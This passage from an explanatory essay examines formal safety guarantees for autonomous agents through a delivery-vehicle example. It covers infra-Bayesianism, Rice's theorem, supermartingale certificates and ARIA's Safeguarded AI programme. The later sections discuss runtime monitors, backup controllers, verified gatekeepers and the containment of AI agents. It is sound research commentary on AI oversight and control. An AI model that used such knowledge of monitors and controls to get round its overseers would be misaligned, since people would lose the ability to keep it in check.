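The logical induction criterion is of little use as a specification, because a reasoner that meets it will still meet it if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. As with □◇*deliver*, no finite record could show a violation. A vehicle could hold absurd beliefs for its whole working life and still comply. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An engineer who needs trustworthy estimates can instead ask the vehicle a few hundred questions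 with known answers and count how often the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right.

### An environment outside every hypothesis

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each with a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict its observations best. Most guarantees for such agents assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Learning theorists call this assumption "realizability", which is unrelated to whether a specification is realizable.

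Suppose the vehicle considers two hypotheses, that people occupy the lane at 40 per cent of crossings or at 60 per cent, and the true figure is 50. Each occupied crossing multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each clear one divides them by 1.5. Once the occupied crossings outnumber the clear ones by 12, the vehicle is over 99 per cent sure of the higher figure. A surplus of 12 in either direction takes 144 crossings on average to arise. Later the surplus reverses, the vehicle becomes equally sure of the lower figure, and it keeps switching between the two forever.

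The agent's predictions are still tolerable. If the two hypotheses began with equal probability, the probability it assigns to the whole record is never less than half of what the better hypothesis assigns. But Demski and Garrabrant list other failures, including poor estimates of averages and of hidden causes. AIXI's known guarantees about actions also assume that the truth is among its hypotheses.

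In this example an engineer could add a third hypothesis, but in general this is impossible. Vanessa Kosoy explained why on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. A world that contains the agent, let alone other agents like it, is therefore too complex to be one of its hypotheses.

Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor proposed infra-Bayesianism to solve this problem, in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result over the set. For example, the vehicle might hypothesize that the chance of the lane being occupied is between 0.4 and 0.6 at every crossing, whatever has happened before. This set contains the true environment,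 along with environments far more complex than the vehicle, such as one where people adjust to its timetable. The vehicle never has to describe them, because it needs only the worst expected result of its plan.

An agent may hold several such sets and give each an ordinary prior probability. It then assumes the worst only within each set and averages across the sets, so it does not have to plan for every conceivable disaster.

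Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the definition for finite cases. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability measure over histories of observations, λ is a weight and b is an offset, neither of them negative. It values a plan with return f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b

A hypothesis is a set of affine measures, and the value of the plan is the smallest that any of them gives.

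### Comparison with robust Markov decision processes

Infra-Bayesianism and robust Markov decision processes both evaluate a strategy under the worst member of a set of probability distributions. The main addition in infra-Bayesianism is an offset, which stops an agent from abandoning a good plan halfway.

Suppose the yard has layout A or layout B, and the vehicle does not know how likely each is. The next order is equally likely to be for the office or the warehouse. Under A, the vehicle can deliver to the office for 10 points, but the front road to the warehouse is blocked. Under B, it cannot reach the office, but the front road is open and a warehouse delivery by that road earns 10. A slow back road to the warehouse is open under both layouts, and a delivery by that road earns 4.

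| Plan for a warehouse order | Average under A | Average under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front road | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 | 5 |
| Back road | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 | 2 |

Before the order arrives, the front road is the better plan. The order turns out to be for the warehouse. An agent that now ignores office orders compares a worst case of 0 on the front road with 4 on the back road, and switches to the back road. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the 5 points that office orders contribute under A as an offset, so it still compares 5 with 2 and stays with the front road. Aryal and colleagues' update rule does this in general by moving the value of the branches that did not happen into the offset b, then rescaling.

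The usual robust model, with rectangular uncertainty, avoids changes of mind more crudely. It lets nature choose layout B for office orders and A for warehouse orders, so the front road is worth 0 from the start and the back road is worth 2. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the layouts for the two kinds of order linked and can guarantee 5.

Whether that is better depends on what the owner wants. The 5 was an average over both kinds of order, and if the layout is A, the vehicle drives to a blocked road and earns nothing. An owner who wants a guarantee for each order should prefer the back road.

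The second addition concerns environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds 1,000 dollars. A closed box holds a million if an accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A worst-case agent that treats the contents as fixed but unknown takes both boxes because that guarantees 1,000 dollars, and it usually gets no more. Aryal and colleagues' agent takes only the closed box, which is the optimal policy. In the yard, drivers who know that the vehicle always gives way may pull out in front of it. Strict guarantees already cover such drivers, because a winning strategy in a synthesis game succeeds even against a driver who has read the vehicle's program. Policy-dependence therefore matters more for the vehicle's performance than for these guarantees.

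Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first to implement an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The program handles only problems without states, so it could not yet run the five-state model of the vehicle. In an environment with unknown probabilities, the agent's worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy, was lower than that of conventional learning agents. This is encouraging for the implementation, but the agent should do better on this measure because it is built to optimise the worst case.

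The theory also helps a little with unforeseen events. Its distributions are over the agent's observations, and a camera can produce only finitely many images, even if nobody can list what may appear in the yard. The possible histories therefore include one in which a loose cable stops the wheels. The theory still can't handle the crushed contact lens, and neither could runtime monitors.

### Is this research worth doing?

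Daniel Dewey, who then led technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, published his doubts about MIRI's theoretical work in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of reasoning such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic account of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason as people do, from human examples and feedback. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping to build safe systems, but he still favoured supporting some of the work because few others would.

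Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that the aim was a general understanding that would help with many kinds of failure. He gave the example of the C programming language, whose designers marked the end of a text with a special character instead of storing its length, a choice that still causes security holes decades later. Supporters also say that the purpose is not formal verification. They compare AI developers to people building a rocket without calculus or orbital mechanics, who need to understand what they are doing before they can check it. Demski and Garrabrant likewise present embedded agency as closer to science than to engineering, and say they do not expect future systems to fail for being "bad at counterfactuals".

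The discussion page *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes Victoria Krakovna's argument that MIRI's research is worth having in a portfolio because it rests on assumptions that no other group explores. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, still called the approach one of the most controversial in the field.

Later developments support Dewey on one point. Today's language-model agents learned from human text and feedback, and the monitors that researchers have tested on them use temporal logic, probabilistic model checking and SMT solvers, none of which came from agent foundations. Soares could still be right that work on agent foundations would prevent mistakes in the design of far more capable systems, but that claim is hard to test. Dewey said the evidence most likely to change his mind would be an axiomatic theory that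 people had used to design or repair an actual AI system. Aryal and colleagues' program is a step towards that, though so far it has solved only problems that they chose to suit the theory.

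## Is proof about the real world the right aim?

Most proposals so far, whether they extend existing theory or replace it, aim at better guarantees. Sceptics have long doubted that any theory can guarantee what a machine will do in the world. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) illustrates this doubt with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

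### What a proof relates

Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished a program's relation to a model from the model's relation to the world. A proof of correctness shows only that the program fits the model. The model behind the Thule system did not include the moon, so a proof would probably not have exposed the problem.

Even within the model, a program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what people meant. Smith's example is a program that factors a number C by finding numbers A and B such that A × B = C. For 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but a program that always answers 1 and C meets the specification. If the programmer forbids the answer 1, the program may still give −1 and −14. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since they show only that two formal descriptions agree.

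Smith thought a theory was missing. He wrote that any adequate theory of correctness would have to cover the relation between model and world, but he was unsure whether anyone could treat that relation formally. The moon example is weak evidence of a missing theory, however, because ordinary LTL could cover the moon, like the contact lens in the yard, once somebody had thought of it.

Smith's remedy was experience, since people who act on a model often find out where it is wrong, provided they can sense the error and recover from it. Simulations cannot replace this experience, because engineers build them from models too. He worried about the American missile defence system planned in the 1980s because nobody could test it in a real war.

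### How much assurance does a proof add?

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, examined the same gap in a very small agent. A robot moves around a grid, picks up rubbish and drops it into bins, following seven short rules. Winikoff proved that it eventually clears the grid by defining a number that measures the work left. A place the robot has inspected counts as the amount of rubbish it has recorded there, and a place it has not inspected counts as one more than the largest amount anywhere. Rubbish the robot is carrying counts half. Inspecting a place, picking up rubbish and dropping it all reduce the number, and the robot never moves twice in a row. The number therefore reaches zero, which means the grid is clean and the robot is carrying nothing.

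Winikoff then ran the robot in situations that broke the proof's unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that the robot's records match the grid. If the records wrongly show a dirty place as clean, the robot leaves the rubbish there and stops. If they show a clean place as dirty, it tries forever to pick up rubbish that isn't there. In one case it recovered by luck, because repeated subtraction had brought its record for the place down to −1, which the program also used as the code for "not yet inspected", so it inspected the place again.

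The specification was also hard to get right. "The grid is eventually clean" is too strong if something blocks a path. Winikoff tried requiring the robot to succeed whenever success is possible, but this is also too strong. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one, success is possible, but no robot can know which door to choose. Best-effort synthesis, developed a decade later, handles this case the same way it handles the vehicle's choice between two roads.

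Winikoff also cited Donald MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90 per cent of them, physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused 4 per cent, and software errors caused at most 3 per cent. A proof that the code met its specification could have prevented only the deaths from software errors. These shares are a weak guide to autonomous agents, because a single failure to intercept a missile caused 28 of the 30 deaths from software errors, and an agent without an operator leaves less room for operator mistakes. Winikoff found verification "too narrowly focussed" on its own, but thought it necessary because testing alone cannot cover the many ways agents may behave. He proposed combining verification with testing.

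### Networks too large and a world partly unknown

Modern agents add a problem that the rubbish robot did not have, because a neural network makes their decisions. A network passes numbers through many simple units. A common kind, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for some x between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants a proof that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, but adding these limits gives only a bound of 2. The engineer has to consider two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first does, so the result never exceeds 1.

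Each unit whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Verifiers avoid most of this work by bounding many cases at once and splitting them only where the bounds are too loose. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, scales to convolutional networks (a type often used for images) with millions of parameters. The property being proved is usually local, such as that no slight change to one particular picture alters the network's answer, so a proof about one picture of a person in the lane does not cover the next picture.

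Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a "very small" language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. He added that a proof may not apply to the real network if it treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. It is also unclear what to prove. An engineer might show that a model's word probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but this is not a property people worry about.

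In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggested a way to deal with networks too large to verify directly. A program analyzes a trained network and writes ordinary Python code that does the same job, and a verifier then checks the code. In what he called a toy example, the code added numbers, and the proof covered all numbers, including those outside the training data. The method works only if the network's skill can be written as a program short enough to verify, and nobody knows whether that is true of driving through a busy yard.

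Hatfield-Dodds's other objection is that the world is partly unknown. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should make only products proven to be safe. Hatfield-Dodds answered that biologists do not yet know what much of human RNA does. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

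A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that advocates had also proposed a much narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requirement concerns only the machine and a list of pathogens, so an engineer could prove that the machine meets it without simulating a human body. But the proof would not protect against a dangerous pathogen missing from the list.

Dickson also discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the failure risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. That would still be worth having, and Dickson supports such uses, but he objects to applying the word "guarantee"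 to the landing as well as the software.

### Questions that no algorithm can decide

Some limits would remain even with a perfect model. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no checker could determine, for every control program, whether the delivery vehicle might ever hit someone.

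1. Take any program P and ask whether it ever halts.
2. Write a control program that drives carefully and runs one instruction of P at every step. If P halts, the vehicle drives at the next person it sees.
3. This vehicle can hit someone if P halts, and otherwise it never does.
4. The checker's answer for the vehicle would therefore settle whether P halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for every program.

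Rice's general proof is similar. The new program runs P silently and, if P halts, goes on to behave like a program that lacks the property. If a program that does nothing forever also lacks the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead. The proof doesn't depend on the language used to state the property, so a new logic would not avoid the problem. In 2025 Aran Nayebi used an argument of this kind to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent that an attacker may have altered will ever violate the safety conditions he defined. The question becomes decidable over a fixed number of steps.

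Rice's theorem excludes only an algorithm that is right about every program and for all time. Engineers can avoid it by asking for less:

- They can restrict the design. A model checker always finishes on a finite model. A checker can also reject every program that comes without a proof, at the cost of turning away some safe ones.
- They can restrict the horizon. If the vehicle receives finitely many possible inputs at each step, it has finitely many runs of 1,000 steps, and an algorithm can examine them all in principle. Even ten inputs per step would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, so the problem may still be too large in practice.
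- They can restrict the property. Instead of "the vehicle never hits anyone", a runtime monitor can enforce a speed limit that depends on the distance to the nearest person.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so finite memory helps little unless the design is simple. The size of the problem limits most engineers more than undecidability does.

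### Guarantees relative to a world model

The best-known reply to the sceptics is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and others published in 2024. Their approach starts from a specification and a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a certificate, a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

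Dickson reads the advocates as promising a failure rate of zero, but the DNA proposal he describes includes the weaker and more reasonable aim of keeping the risk "below a conservatively specified bound". Hatfield-Dodds objects, more convincingly, that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the effort on listing possible threats directly. But moving the problem can help, because an engineer can measure whether the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared and a critic can dispute the figure, whereas nobody can inspect a billion parameters for an assumption about brakes.

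Certificates are useful because they are often much easier to check than to find. Take the slow vehicle, which has a 0.0001 chance of a collision at each crossing, and the owner's limit of 10 per cent over 1,000 crossings. The certificate gives every situation a score. The score is 0.0001 × k while the vehicle is running with k crossings left, and 1 once it has collided. A checker has to confirm only that the average score never rises from one crossing to the next:

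0.9999 × 0.0001(k − 1) + 0.0001 × 1 ≤ 0.0001k

The score starts at 0.1, so its average at the end is at most 0.1. Because a collision scores 1 and no situation scores less than 0, the probability of a collision is also at most 0.1. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. For a complicated system, engineers can train a neural network to compute the score. The checker then has to confirm the inequality in every state, which again requires neural-network verification, though this network may be much smaller than the agent's.

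Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has built a £59 million programme on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan by programme director Ammann, includes a design that avoids verifying a large network. The design combines a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers how the three behave together. In the yard, a network of any size could propose a speed. A small program would approve it only if the vehicle could still stop in time, and otherwise a simple backup would brake. The proof would hold whatever the network proposed. This overcomes the objection about size for any limit that a small program can enforce, but nobody has such a program for a requirement like "do not mislead the user".

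### What ARIA funds

The 22 projects in the programme's theory strand all aim to create a language in which people and AI systems can combine different kinds of models, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets (a notation for concurrent events). The models can have infinite state spaces. The language also has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller has a probability for each possibility, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller has no basis for choosing probabilities. Robust Markov decision processes and infra-Bayesianism both address Knightian uncertainty. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to create infra-Bayesianism, leads one of the projects, and another develops supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

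Specifications may compare what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. People sometimes get hurt in a yard even when no delivery vehicle is involved, so "the chance of an injury is at most 1 per cent" may be impossible to meet even if the vehicle never leaves its bay. A bound on how much risk the vehicle adds is achievable, but it requires a causal model of the yard without the vehicle.

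Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which most databases are based, and calls it "a new foundation". Much of the plan is to join existing formalisms in one language, which counts as an extension by the stricter test, though some of the projects may still produce new mathematical objects. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Her term is close to the one Smith proposed in 1985.

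ARIA has changed much of the original plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI capabilities needed | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools | Ordinary frontier models would soon have most of these capabilities |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first | The need there is most urgent, and results come sooner |
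| Wider goal | International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" | Make society more resilient | Timely agreement has become less likely |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations. ARIA later said that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

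Eight cybersecurity projects now have funding, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A further £20 million call invites teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team then attacks each system, which gives the kind of feedback that Smith wanted and a proof cannot give.

ARIA did not say it made the change because the physical world proved too hard to model, but the change moves the programme towards systems for which good models exist. A processor's rules are written down, unlike the behaviour of people in a yard. An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides some evidence that proofs work well for systems with good models. According to Ammann, its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

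### Do cheaper proofs change the sceptics' case?

In 1985, Smith put the limit of program verification at several hundred lines of code, while the planned missile defence system needed at least ten million. That gap has narrowed sharply, as the proofs for 123 software libraries in OSS-Verify show. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind took four weeks to verify parts of the protocol behind the messaging service Signal. Its system found no new flaws and correctly failed to verify older versions with known flaws. The project did not cover the whole Signal app and benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation.

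The specifications in these projects were unusually easy to obtain. Almost everyone agrees that a program should not read memory outside its data, and cryptographers had already worked out what a messaging protocol must guarantee. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes an even easier case, in which Harmonic's AI system proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library was equivalent to the original. The original program served as the specification there, but no existing program defines good conduct in the yard. Metz, in the newspaper report *Cyber Defence*, describes a similar difficulty with ordinary applications, whose designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

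Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, but he doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He now looks too pessimistic about programming problems, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for more than three-quarters of a set of contest problems. His argument still stands for models of people, because there is no comparable evidence that AI can write accurate ones.

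Proofs that are easy to produce also do not remove the need for learned agents. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. He adds that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

The larger effect of faster proofs is on how engineers deal with assumptions. When a proof takes years by hand, as the seL4 kernel's did, engineers have a strong reason not to change the model. If a new proof takes a day, they can add the moon or the loose cable to the model as soon as they learn of it and prove the design again. They can also try weaker assumptions to see which ones the proof depends on. As proofs multiply, Ammann expects errors in the specifications and assumptions to matter most,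 so her programme funds tools that help people audit these. It also funds work on another of Dickson's concerns, how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

Repairing the model after each surprise works only if the first surprise is tolerable. The maintainers of a library can fix a bug and prove the new version correct, though an attacker may already have used the bug. If the delivery vehicle's missing assumption is discovered only after the vehicle kills someone, a new proof protects only other people.
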